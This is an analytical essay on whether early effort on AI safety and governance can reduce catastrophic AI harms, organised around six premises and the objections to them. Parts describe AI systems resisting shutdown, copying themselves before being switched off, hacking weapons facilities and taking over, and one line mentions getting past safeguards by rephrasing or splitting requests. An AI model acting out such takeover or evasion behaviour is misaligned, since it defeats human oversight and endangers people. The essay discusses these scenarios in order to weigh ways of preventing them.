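# Can close attention to AI development reduce the harms of advanced AI?

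## The claim and the six premises it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety and AI governance are young fields concerned with limiting the harm AI may do. Safety researchers study why AI systems misbehave and how to prevent it. AI governance means the laws, standards, company commitments and international agreements that shape how people develop and use AI. Both fields depend on the assumption that effort made while the technology is still developing changes how much harm AI eventually causes. Critics dispute this assumption on several grounds.

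The claim is that close attention to the development of AI can make the worst outcomes of advanced AI less likely or less severe. Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, including systems well beyond today's. This bar is slightly lower than the one for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped prepare, defines AGI in its glossary as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

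"Less likely or less severe" can be defined in terms of expected value, which is the average of an action's possible results, each weighted by its probability. If the only outcome considered is a catastrophe with probability p and a loss of size L, the expected loss is p × L. Attention helps if it makes that product smaller than it would otherwise have been. For example, preventing a terrorist from getting a pathogen design from a chatbot lowers p, while stockpiling vaccines lowers L.

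### Three stronger claims it does not require

A catastrophe can be worth trying to prevent even if it is unlikely. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points to a survey from December 2023 in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. Someone who accepts that figure can still think the risk is far too high to ignore. Such answers are informed guesses, and Bengio does not think they are enough to drive policy by themselves.

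The claim also doesn't require AI to be the most important problem in the world. A person who ranks pandemics or nuclear war first can consistently believe that more work on AI would do a lot of good, because that depends on what the next researcher or the next million dollars would add, not on the total size of the problem.

The third claim people often attach is longtermism, the view that the vast number of people who may live in the far future should dominate present decisions. People connect it to the claim examined here through the idea of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of comparable size. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that philosophers such as Toby Ord also count a permanent collapse of civilisation or a dystopia with no way out, but it uses the term mainly for extinction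 because most of the public debate does. Longtermists include every later generation in L, but the claim doesn't require this. If some effort cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4%, it would save, in expectation, one in a hundred of the eight billion or so people now alive, or about 80 million. Rejecting longtermism leaves the stakes smaller but still large, and the difference matters when AI competes with other causes for money.

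### What counts as attention

Attention here means sustained effort directed at how people build and use AI. It consists of research labour, money, computing power, law-making and oversight, all of which have other uses.

The central technical example is alignment research, where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. One difficulty with this definition is that a developer, a user and the wider public may intend different things. A more routine example is testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Developers also layer imperfect safeguards so that one may work where another fails.

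Governance work includes frontier AI safety frameworks, in which frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models of their time) set out the protections they will add once their models reach particular thresholds. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. Governance work also includes incident reporting. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an international group of experts assessed 24 countries and found reasonably stable systems for reporting incidents and near misses in fewer than 30% of them.

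Bengio gives a reason to consider both alignment and coordination. If the world's governments and companies could coordinate perfectly, they could refrain from any experiment that risked creating an uncontrollable system, and alignment would be less pressing. If researchers solved alignment but nobody solved coordination, a person, company or government could still use a perfectly obedient system to dominate everyone else.

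Attention takes resources from other work, which is easy to see with computing power. A frontier developer splits its chips among serving customers, capability research (work meant to make AI able to do more) and safety research, and a chip used for safety research is unavailable for the other two. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models that choice from an assumed starting share of 5% for safety. The proposals he cites are much higher. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems, though a pledge counts as attention only once the chips are in use for that work. In 2024 Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

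Public awareness is different from close attention. Bengio observes that many people, including decision-makers, now know that AI might cause a catastrophe, but he questions how many of them would take unusual steps to prevent one. A country can be very alarmed about AI and still fund no research and pass no laws. Awareness may lead to attention, but it can also lead to nothing, or to a hurried, harmful policy.

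### The harms at issue

Four kinds of harm recur in the debate. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The second is misuse, meaning deliberate harm by people, from fraud and cyberattacks to biological weapons. The third is that AI could make war between great powers more likely, for instance by destabilizing nuclear deterrence, or let a small group seize and keep power. The fourth and most familiar is economic disruption. Some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others expect wide automation to cut employment and wages.

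The evidence for these premises is uneven. The World Internet Conference assessment concluded that misuse was already doing tangible damage, but that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remained poorly understood. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as autonomous operation.

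### From Turing to the frontier companies

The worry is about as old as the computer. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing argued that machines able to learn from experience would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". The mathematician I. J. Good described how this could happen. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any person at all such work could design a still better machine, and so on. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces this idea to 1959, and Good later named it the intelligence explosion. Good added that the first of these machines would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) classes most of the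 thinking before 2000 as extremely speculative. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case more systematic, above all in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, and that a wide range of goals would give a system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown.

In January 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for research on how to make AI robust and beneficial. On May 30, 2023 hundreds of experts signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who twenty years earlier had placed people who predicted runaway machine progress at or beyond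 "the visionary fringe". By 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that the time gained from slower development should be used for safety research. Sceptics replied to the 2023 statement that its corporate signatories went on building the technology, and that a company benefits from a reputation for making something so powerful. The signatures are good evidence that the concern had reached the people building AI, but weaker evidence that it is correct.

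### The six premises

Set out as an argument, the claim and the recommendation that usually follows it need six premises:

1. The outcome is open to influence.
2. People can do useful work in advance, before the most dangerous systems exist.
3. Measures exist that reduce the danger.
4. Developers and governments would not take all of those measures anyway.
5. The effort does not do more harm than good.
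6. The effort is worth its cost, compared with other uses of the same people and money.

An opponent needs to refute only one of the six premises, but must refute it for every available kind of attention, because the claim is only that some effort helps. Supporters must show that all six hold for the same effort. If people campaign for a safeguard that works but that companies would install anyway, and for a law that would not otherwise pass but that achieves nothing, the two campaigns together reduce no harm.

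Fatalists reject premise 1 because they think it is too late to contain AI and that competition between companies and states will settle what happens. Some optimists reject it because they think advanced systems will turn out kind whatever anyone does, and people who think such systems are impossible see nothing to influence. A subtler objection is that AI will matter enormously but nobody can steer it. In the 2018 EA Global talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff*, Ben Garfinkel distinguished importance from leverage. Leverage requires an outcome that could go either way and whose effects will probably stay foreseeably good or bad far into the future. Garfinkel's candidates included permanently damaging conflict and early decisions about design or governance that become permanent. The claim requires less permanence than that, but it does require effects that people can foresee. The *International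 AI Safety Report 2026* states that the trajectory of AI "is not fixed", which expresses this premise but does not prove it.

Critics who call the effort premature dispute premise 2. They argue that nobody can sensibly regulate AGI or make it safe because nobody knows what it will look like. The 2026 report takes this difficulty seriously and describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A UN scientific panel (2026) put the risk of waiting more sharply in July, warning that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Bengio replies to the critics that laws, regulators and treaties take years, if not decades, to set up, and that nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

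The objection to premise 3 is that trying to reduce the danger is futile, and some of the people most afraid of AI come close to saying so. Burden asks how humanity could ever win against a superintelligent system that can, by definition, outwit it at every turn. Bengio, who wants far more safety research, says that nobody yet knows how to make an AGI behave as its developers intend. Others doubt the legal route because software is easy to modify and hide, which makes a treaty on it hard to verify. Existing safeguards have become harder to attack, but users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. However, premise 3 requires only a reduction in danger, not a guarantee of safety, so partial measures can satisfy it.

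The charge of redundancy concerns premise 4. Companies want products that do what customers ask, so perhaps they will solve alignment in the ordinary course of business. Burden relates Garfinkel's analogy that most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane leave at least one open, yet nobody expects to board such a plane, because designers have every reason to avoid it. Progress in capability may also bring some alignment, since understanding what an operator wants is part of being intelligent. Bengio counters with fossil fuels and thalidomide, where companies profited while others bore the risks. Existing incentives may well lead developers to fix faults that annoy customers, but it is harder to see why they would lead developers to guard against a small chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people. A related argument, which Swoboda and colleagues call Checkpoints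 for Intervention, is that people will have many occasions to step in before a catastrophe. The dispute is over whether people would use those occasions without earlier preparation.

Premise 5 fails if the effort backfires. Safety research can make AI more capable, and safeguards that look adequate may encourage developers to build more dangerous systems. The best-known objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy, and increases hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the Distraction Argument and find no evidence that such talk causes investment; they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the talk and the investment. The argument is also about discourse, which is closer to awareness than to attention as defined above. An incident-reporting rule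 or a test for dangerous capabilities can address both present and future harms. But a legislature's time is limited, and time given to hypothetical systems is unavailable for existing ones.

That last worry also applies to premise 6, which concerns what we would give up. Slower progress could delay medical and economic benefits, and money spent on AI safety could have gone to other causes. Some critics add that the case resembles Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake makes even a tiny probability decisive. Bengio replies that 5% is far from tiny and that losses can be unacceptable without being infinite. If the survey figure is even roughly right, his reply answers the comparison with Pascal. But it does not show that the next million dollars would do more good in AI safety than in preventing pandemics, which depends on how much danger the money would remove in each field.

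## Whether present effort can change the outcome

Even if AI will be enormously important, it doesn't follow that working on it is a good way to shape the future. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued this in his EA Global talk, using examples such as electricity, steel and the steam engine. These technologies changed the world, but it is hard to name anything a person could have done early on to make their long-run effects foreseeably better.

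Garfinkel imagines an Englishman in 1780 who knows that industry is coming and wants it to go well for people living today. In a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he moved the date to 1750. The Englishman might have tried to spread the technology to whichever country he thought should lead, or to speed up economic growth in the belief that this would have good long-run effects. Neither option looks very promising. Britain's dominance had faded a good deal two centuries later, and even a large organisation might have struggled to change the institutions behind it. Someone in 10,000 BC who wanted to improve the consequences of farming would have had even less idea where to start.

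Whether present effort can help depends partly on how soon the largest changes from AI arrive. An ancient Greek who noticed that some eels give electric shocks could do nothing to influence electrification in the 1800s, and Garfinkel doubts that anyone in the 1950s could have foreseeably influenced today's AI policy. If the largest changes are many decades away, people now may lack even the right concepts for them. Changes within two decades will probably involve systems that resemble current ones, which people can already study.

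### Where AI might differ from steam

Garfinkel considers three routes by which AI might offer the leverage that steam did not: instability, lock-in and accidents.

Instability mostly means war between great powers. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to strike back. AI could weaken that expectation by helping one side find the other's missiles, or by guiding underwater drones that track its submarines. Autonomous weapons might also escalate a crisis before anyone could step in. Garfinkel found these concerns plausible but barely researched, and he wasn't sure that working on AI was the best way to reduce the risk of war. Hypersonic missiles and the choice of national leaders might matter as much. He had a further reservation that applies only from a very long-term perspective, which he called "somewhat callous": a war that is mid-sized by historical standards may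 leave little trace after many generations.

Lock-in means that an early decision about the design or governance of AI becomes permanent, or nearly so. The US Constitution is a partial precedent. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that its framers, brought to the present, would be horrified by some things but glad that the separation of powers survives. Such precedents are rare, however, and the influence of states seems to decay over time. Ancient Egypt was a dominant power for thousands of years but has little influence now. It is also hard to know what to make permanent when everything around it will change. AI might be different because people may come to write their values and institutions into software and then step back from running things. Such code could be much harder to change than a constitution. Even so, in 2018 Garfinkel thought it fairly unlikely that anyone would make truly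 irreversible decisions about AI soon.

The accident route has the most developed literature, and Garfinkel was unhappy with much of it. In the standard story, one system leaps far ahead of all others, receives a simple goal and causes disaster by pursuing it too literally. Garfinkel questioned whether one system would leap so far ahead. He also pointed out that training shapes a system's behaviour while its abilities grow, so developers don't build a capable system first and give it a goal afterwards. If progress is gradual, people should see small failures, and have a chance to correct them, before they face catastrophic ones. Enough research might also fix a technical fault, whereas preventing a great-power war may take institutions stronger than any that have existed.

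Garfinkel still ranked AI safety and governance ahead of most alternatives. He thought no cause offered high assurance of improving the long-run future, and that a plausible path to influence was enough to justify the ranking.

### Persistent states

Garfinkel's challenge is to find something that could go either way and, once settled, would last. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) describes in general terms what such a thing would look like. Greaves and MacAskill are defending strong longtermism, but their description is useful whether or not one accepts that view.

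The set S contains every state the world could be in at a single moment, each specified in full detail. History is a path through S. A persistent state is a region A within S such that, once the world is in A, the expected time before it leaves is extremely long. The world can still change a great deal while it stays in A. Human existence and human extinction are both persistent states by this definition.

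Lasting influence is possible if the following conditions hold:

1. There are at least two persistent states, and they differ significantly in value.
2. The world is not yet in any of them but might settle into one in the foreseeable future.
3. Some action available now changes the probability that it settles into a better one rather than a worse one.

In the simplest case, the world will enter either a good state worth G per year or a bad one worth B per year, and either would last T years on average. An action that raises the probability of the good state by d has an expected benefit of d × (G − B) × T. If d is 0.1 percentage points and T is 10,000 years, the expected benefit equals ten years of the difference in value between the two states.

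In the same model, a world with a constant annual chance r of leaving its current state stays in it for 1/r years on average. A regime with a 1% annual chance of falling lasts about a century, and one with a chance of one in 100,000 lasts about 100,000 years. Garfinkel uses Egypt to argue that r has so far been high for every state and culture. The disagreement about lock-in is over whether advanced AI could lower r by several orders of magnitude.

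Greaves and MacAskill apply the idea first to an AI takeover. In their scenario, an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described produces a system far beyond human abilities, which then probably suppresses or eliminates humanity, for the reasons Bostrom gave. From then on, the system could copy itself as easily as people copy software, and it would never age. The value of the future would depend largely on its goals. Alignment research and policy work on cooperation between countries and companies might change the odds. Greaves and MacAskill give a numerical estimate of what spending on this work would achieve, but they concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide the estimate.

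This story begins with the rapid self-improvement that Garfinkel questioned. But a takeover could last just as long if it took forty years instead of a week.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill notes that an AI that took over would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own rather than leave the universe empty. Anyone who calls the takeover bad for the long term therefore has to judge that this civilisation would be worse than one run by people. He suspects most readers will make that judgement, but argues that if they do, they have no strong reason to refuse to compare other lasting outcomes, such as American and Chinese hegemony.

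The other application is to an authoritarian government that develops superintelligent AI first, with enough of a lead to dominate the world. An AI police force could prevent rebellions and an AI army could rule out coups. The leader's death need not end the regime, because he could hand power to an AI successor that had learned his goals from his speech and behaviour. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes how a regime might similarly train an AI system to enforce a written constitution, keep copies of the system in several places, and periodically reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted from it. The rulers could entrench themselves in stages. If they could secure ten years in power and use them to secure twenty more, then forty, they would reach what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity".

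This second route depends on alignment, because a dictator cannot leave his country to an AI system unless he can get it to pursue his goals reliably. Progress on alignment could therefore make a takeover less likely and a permanent dictatorship more feasible, which is a reason to count governance among the efforts that might change the outcome.

### Technological determinism

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that people have very little say in how AI develops. It compares humanity to a stream that still reaches the bottom of a valley when people put barriers in its way. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil are at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

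Much of the evidence that Barnett and his two co-authors give is about independent discovery. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. When Cortés reached the Aztecs, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, he found irrigation, street grids, a monarch and tax officials. Barnett and his co-authors accept that societies can restrict a technology that has good substitutes, as the United States did with nuclear power. But nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. They think AI is more like nuclear weapons, because a country that refused it would soon fall far behind.

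Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 80,000 Hours interview that technology only opens a door, and that military and economic competition forces people through it. Any group can ignore a new technology for a while, but once a rival gains an advantage from it, the others must adopt it or lose ground. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) draws on Dafoe's earlier work to argue that this constraint operates at a large scale, even if everyone remains free to make uncompetitive choices locally and temporarily. Dafoe still thinks effort can matter, and he advises putting it where it can have a lasting effect rather than where competition will cancel it out.

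The history does not fit the stream analogy neatly. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. He also argues that people can choose the order in which they develop technologies. Nothing about computers requires tools for cyberattack to come before tools for defence. His most serious objection is that the Mechanize thesis is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a neglected technology must not have offered a decisive advantage. This objection is fair against the sweeping version of the thesis, but less so against the narrower claim about technologies with quick and overwhelming benefits, since one can say in advance that AI looks like one of them. Another critic, Jan Kulveit, objects that the thesis treats humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent.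 Coordination may improve, though hoping for this is not evidence that it will happen.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that somebody will build AI able to do nearly every job, but they allow that people may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use. Premise 1 is compatible with all of that. Even if automation is inevitable, the AI systems that run the economy could either do what their developers intend or not, and power could be widely shared or held by one person.

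Competition would refute the premise only if it also determined how carefully developers build, and it might. If safeguards are slow and expensive, the companies that skip them could pull ahead, and in a phrase that *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes from MacInnes and colleagues, "what is effective becomes mandatory". But some safeguards are cheap, and some make a product more useful. The pressure to skip safeguards depends on how much time and money each measure takes and on what rivals do, which formal models of AI races try to capture.

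Belief in inevitability can also be partly self-fulfilling. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who expect AI to transform society feel pressure to develop it first. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently suggested AI development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He may well have been right, but as a senator he also had some influence over whether Congress would legislate one.

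### Whether effects wash out

Even if competition leaves some room to act, the effects of acting might fade. Under what Greaves and MacAskill call the washing-out hypothesis, the expected difference between the results of two actions shrinks over time, quickly enough that near-term effects dominate. They accept that this is true of some decisions. If a benefit halves every fifty years, its total never exceeds about 72 years of the benefit at its initial level, however long civilisation lasts.

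Almost every regime and institution has eventually changed or collapsed, which seems to support the hypothesis that the effects of present efforts fade. MacAskill replies in the Forethought essay that this instability had particular causes: rulers died and could not control what their successors valued, new inventions upset the balance of power, and foreign rivals invaded. He argues that advanced AI could weaken each of these causes, so a long history of unpredictable change could still end in a lasting outcome. He estimates that the variance in the future's expected value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

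That estimate is a personal judgement about technologies nobody has yet built. Removing only some causes of change would also not make a regime permanent, because the risks from the others still add up. A dictatorship that had abolished death and rebellion but still faced a 1% annual chance of conquest would last a century on average, like many before it. MacAskill answers that a single power might come to dominate the world, or that defence might become permanently easier than attack. But permanent entrenchment requires removing every cause of change, which is considerably less likely than removing any one of them.

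David Manheim (2025), in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, is sceptical for a different reason. He doubts that anyone can shape the long-run future with even moderate confidence, because societies are complicated and there are few precedents for steering them over centuries. He thinks many interventions would help in some futures and do harm in others. In the comments, Tyler John replied that powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals would let people determine the far future. Manheim answered that the purpose of alignment research is to get such goals into AI systems, and that most people would class this research as closer to preventing existential risk.

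Manheim makes an exception for avoiding extinction, where he thinks AI safety and biosecurity may offer clear points of leverage. So a person can believe that attempts to improve the distant future mostly have little lasting effect and still accept premise 1 for the worst AI outcomes. Defeating the premise would require a much broader claim. Greaves and MacAskill point out that intractability would defeat their argument only if every option open to society had a negligible expected effect on the far future, and if it were nearly certain that no option with a significant effect would appear later, even with more research.

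### Cluelessness

A lasting effect might still turn out to be harmful. The worry known as cluelessness is that nobody can foresee whether an action's very long-run effects are good or bad, even on average. Greaves and MacAskill distinguish five versions of this worry.

Even a trivial choice, such as which shop to go to, can slightly change when people meet and have children, and so change who exists centuries later. Those effects may be huge, but there is no reason to expect them to favour either shop, so they cancel out in expected value. Greaves and MacAskill say that AI safety research is different because it has an intended effect. One would have to be very pessimistic to think that such research is as likely to make AI more dangerous as to make it safer.

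"Conscious unawareness" is harder to dismiss. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never have thought of promoting science. People today may be missing something equally important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that every decision uses a simplified model, that one can add a catch-all possibility for whatever one hasn't thought of, and that it isn't irrational to assess the known options even if better ones exist. These replies defend using expected value under ignorance, but they give less assurance that the answer will be right. The medieval planner could have added a catch-all and still chosen to spread Christianity by violence.

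Two more versions concern the probabilities. The first is that, with so little evidence, any particular figure for the effect of AI safety work may seem arbitrary. The second is that perhaps a rational person should have a range of figures instead of a single one, and should call one option better only if it is better across the whole range. Greaves and MacAskill reply to both that only unreasonably pessimistic figures would overturn their conclusion. They admit that this is contentious, and that it is less clear for ranges than for single figures.

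The fifth version is ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds. Many people would rather bet on an urn with fifty red and fifty black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. A donor with this preference might fund malaria nets, whose effects researchers have measured, rather than AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill think such aversion is irrational. They add that an altruist who has it should care more about uncertainty in how the world turns out than about uncertainty in their own contribution. The danger from AI is already very uncertain, and working on it need not add to that uncertainty.

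Greaves and MacAskill list the treatment of cluelessness among the weakest points in their case for longtermism. Cluelessness is a weaker objection to premise 1, which requires only that some effort foreseeably reduces a catastrophe. We can judge that an AI takeover would be terrible for the people who live through it without predicting the distant future. Cluelessness is a stronger objection to proposals whose benefits depend on a long chain of reactions, such as helping one country overtake another in the hope that its values will prevail for centuries.

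### If only the next few decades count

For someone with a horizon of thirty years, T in the formula above is at most thirty. Without the vast multiplier, an action has to shift the probability more, or prevent a larger loss, to be worth the same effort. But the losses are still large, since each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today.

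Several of the objections are also much weaker here. A war that historians would call mid-sized could kill millions of people, even if no one could detect its effects in a thousand years. A surveillance state that collapses after forty years will still have taken up most of its subjects' adult lives. Garfinkel's Englishman had no obvious way to improve the year 2000, but he would have known how to start getting children out of the cotton mills, and he could have found out within his lifetime whether he was succeeding. In the discussion of Manheim's post, Nick Laing observed that people who deliberately improved the future mostly did so by winning concrete changes in the laws and norms of their own day.

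Even if determinism is true, present effort can matter to someone with a short horizon. Barnett and colleagues write that barriers only delay the inevitable, but to someone who counts only the next thirty years, delaying a catastrophe by thirty years is as good as preventing it. Delay would also hold back AI's benefits, including the medical cures that Barnett and colleagues hope for, so this person has no general reason to favour delay.

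Two doubts remain for the short-term view. The most dangerous systems might arrive after the thirty years are up, leaving little to prevent before then except lesser harms. Competition could also leave developers little freedom during the years that matter to this view. People who take the long-term view can hope that countries will eventually learn to coordinate, but those concerned with the next few decades need that to happen soon, or need safeguards undemanding enough that companies will adopt them while still competing.

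## Whether useful work can be done in advance

People may be able to influence an outcome eventually, but not while it is still too far away. Premise 2, that people can do useful work before the most dangerous systems exist, may therefore be true at some times but not others. In the 2010s, some of the best-known builders of AI thought it was still too early for such work.

### The objection that it is too early

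At a San Francisco conference in March 2016, Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). Ng had worked on AI at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He explained his reasoning most clearly in an interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He accepted that people might one day die of pollution on a crowded Mars, and that AI might turn "evil" in hundreds or thousands of years. But he thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms from those that existed then, and he said of the danger, "I don't know how to productively work on that." In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that such fears were already leading policymakers to misallocate resources.

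Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, likened work on aligning superhuman AI to work on turbojet safety in 1920, in a passage reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. He expected engineers to make AI safe by refining it step by step, as they had with cars and aeroplanes, and thought mistakes along the way might hurt some people but would not wipe out humanity. Gizmodo reported that he also compared regulating AI to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. In 2024 he still thought researchers first needed some hint of how to design a system smarter than a house cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*.

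Ng's forecast relied on the limits of supervised learning, which needs data that people have labelled. Language models have since overcome much of that limit by learning from ordinary text. LeCun's method is to build a system, see how it fails and fix it, which is roughly how developers improve chatbots today. This works as long as no single failure is too large to recover from. LeCun asserts that none will be, but the aviation analogy can't establish this, because no plane crash could have killed everyone.

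### Waiting for a checkpoint

Someone who thinks the danger is real can still prefer to wait because they expect plenty of chances to intervene later. Swoboda and colleagues set this out as a formal argument. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. People could intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they are able to prevent the catastrophe.

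The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, nobody should build one. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that an early superintelligence would depend on people for chips and electricity, so it would have reason to keep them alive. Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

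Swoboda and colleagues place little trust in checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. By definition, such a system would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, hack into a weapons facility instead of waiting for access, and copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to shut it down. But this argument depends on the definition. A system that is only somewhat better than people at most things might manage some of this and fail at the rest, and the first dangerous systems may well be like this.

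Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then agree not to build it. New models have shown abilities that developers did not predict, and the tools for looking inside them can give plausible but misleading explanations. No frontier developer joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues infer that developers will not hold back when more money is at stake. That inference is a little hasty, because companies that refused to pause over models they thought harmless might behave differently over one that had visibly tried to escape. Amodei, who now favours slower development, thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023.

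But a checkpoint is of little use to people who haven't prepared for it. A government that wants to stop a training run needs both a test that reveals the danger and the legal power to act on the result, and it can't create either in a week. If the checkpoints argument is right, it supports preparing both early.

### Which work to do early

Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the right time to act depends on the type of work. His case for waiting was that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, a problem he called nearsightedness. A researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may find that she picked the wrong risk or the wrong part of it, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools make it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research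 done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

Other effects favour an early start:

- Course setting means finding out whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction. A correction is worth more the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement covers lasting gains in skill, organisation or political influence. Someone who is going to take a degree should take it early, to have more years in which to use it.
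- Growth means using labour or money now to obtain more of it later. Ord suggested that an hour spent recruiting people to a young field could produce a hundred extra hours of work.
- Serial depth matters when research has to proceed in stages, each needing the one before, so that a late start can't be made up by hiring more people. Ord was least sure of this effect.

If recruitment lets a field grow by 20% a year, one extra worker today becomes about 95 after 25 years. Ord had roughly that horizon in mind, because the median expert in a survey he used gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, and the most prominent researchers said 2050. He therefore advised the field to spend its next decade mostly on growth and course setting, and to leave most specific research until later. He made an exception for some early technical work, because without it nobody could tell whether the risk was credible,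 and academics would not take the field seriously.

Ord's distinction weakens LeCun's analogy. Although nobody in 1920 could have tested a turbojet, Britain already had an official inspector of aircraft accidents, and the organisation that grew out of that post helped investigate the crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner, in the 1950s.

### Szilard and nuclear secrecy

People who favour early work on AI often cite past attempts to address a technology's dangers in advance. Katja Grace examined two of them in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. MIRI had an interest in finding that early work helps, but she found both cases to be weaker evidence for this than their reputations suggested.

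The first concerns the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who began thinking about a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before the first bomb. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Grace's findings that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* quotes Szilard's prediction that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

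The discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 gave Szilard something definite to keep secret. By early April 1939 he and his friends had won support for a pact to withhold such results from a rival group in Washington, the editor of the main American physics journal and two prominent British physicists. They still needed Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris. The French doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and a news release had misled them into thinking Americans had already published the key result. They cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late. The French team's next paper estimated how many neutrons each fission releases, and it led physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

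Szilard had more success in 1940. The kind of reactor they had in mind needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon would work, and a senior colleague asked Fermi to keep the result secret. German physicists measured the same quantity, got it wrong and turned to deuterium, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Grace concludes more cautiously that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that it was far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. She also finds that the warning he and Einstein sent to Roosevelt led to a committee that does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

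The story fits Ord's account fairly well. Szilard's technical ideas of 1935 came to nothing, but his scheme for handling dangerous results reappeared almost unchanged in the telegrams of 1939. The secrecy that finally worked covered discoveries only months old. The French were wrong to expect no atomic bomb for many years, if ever. They were right about the only design physicists had then considered, which needed tons of natural uranium, but the bombs dropped in 1945 used a rare isotope and an element that nobody had discovered when the French made their forecast. LeCun could likewise be right that language models will never become superintelligent and still be wrong about how much time there is before superintelligence.

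### Asilomar

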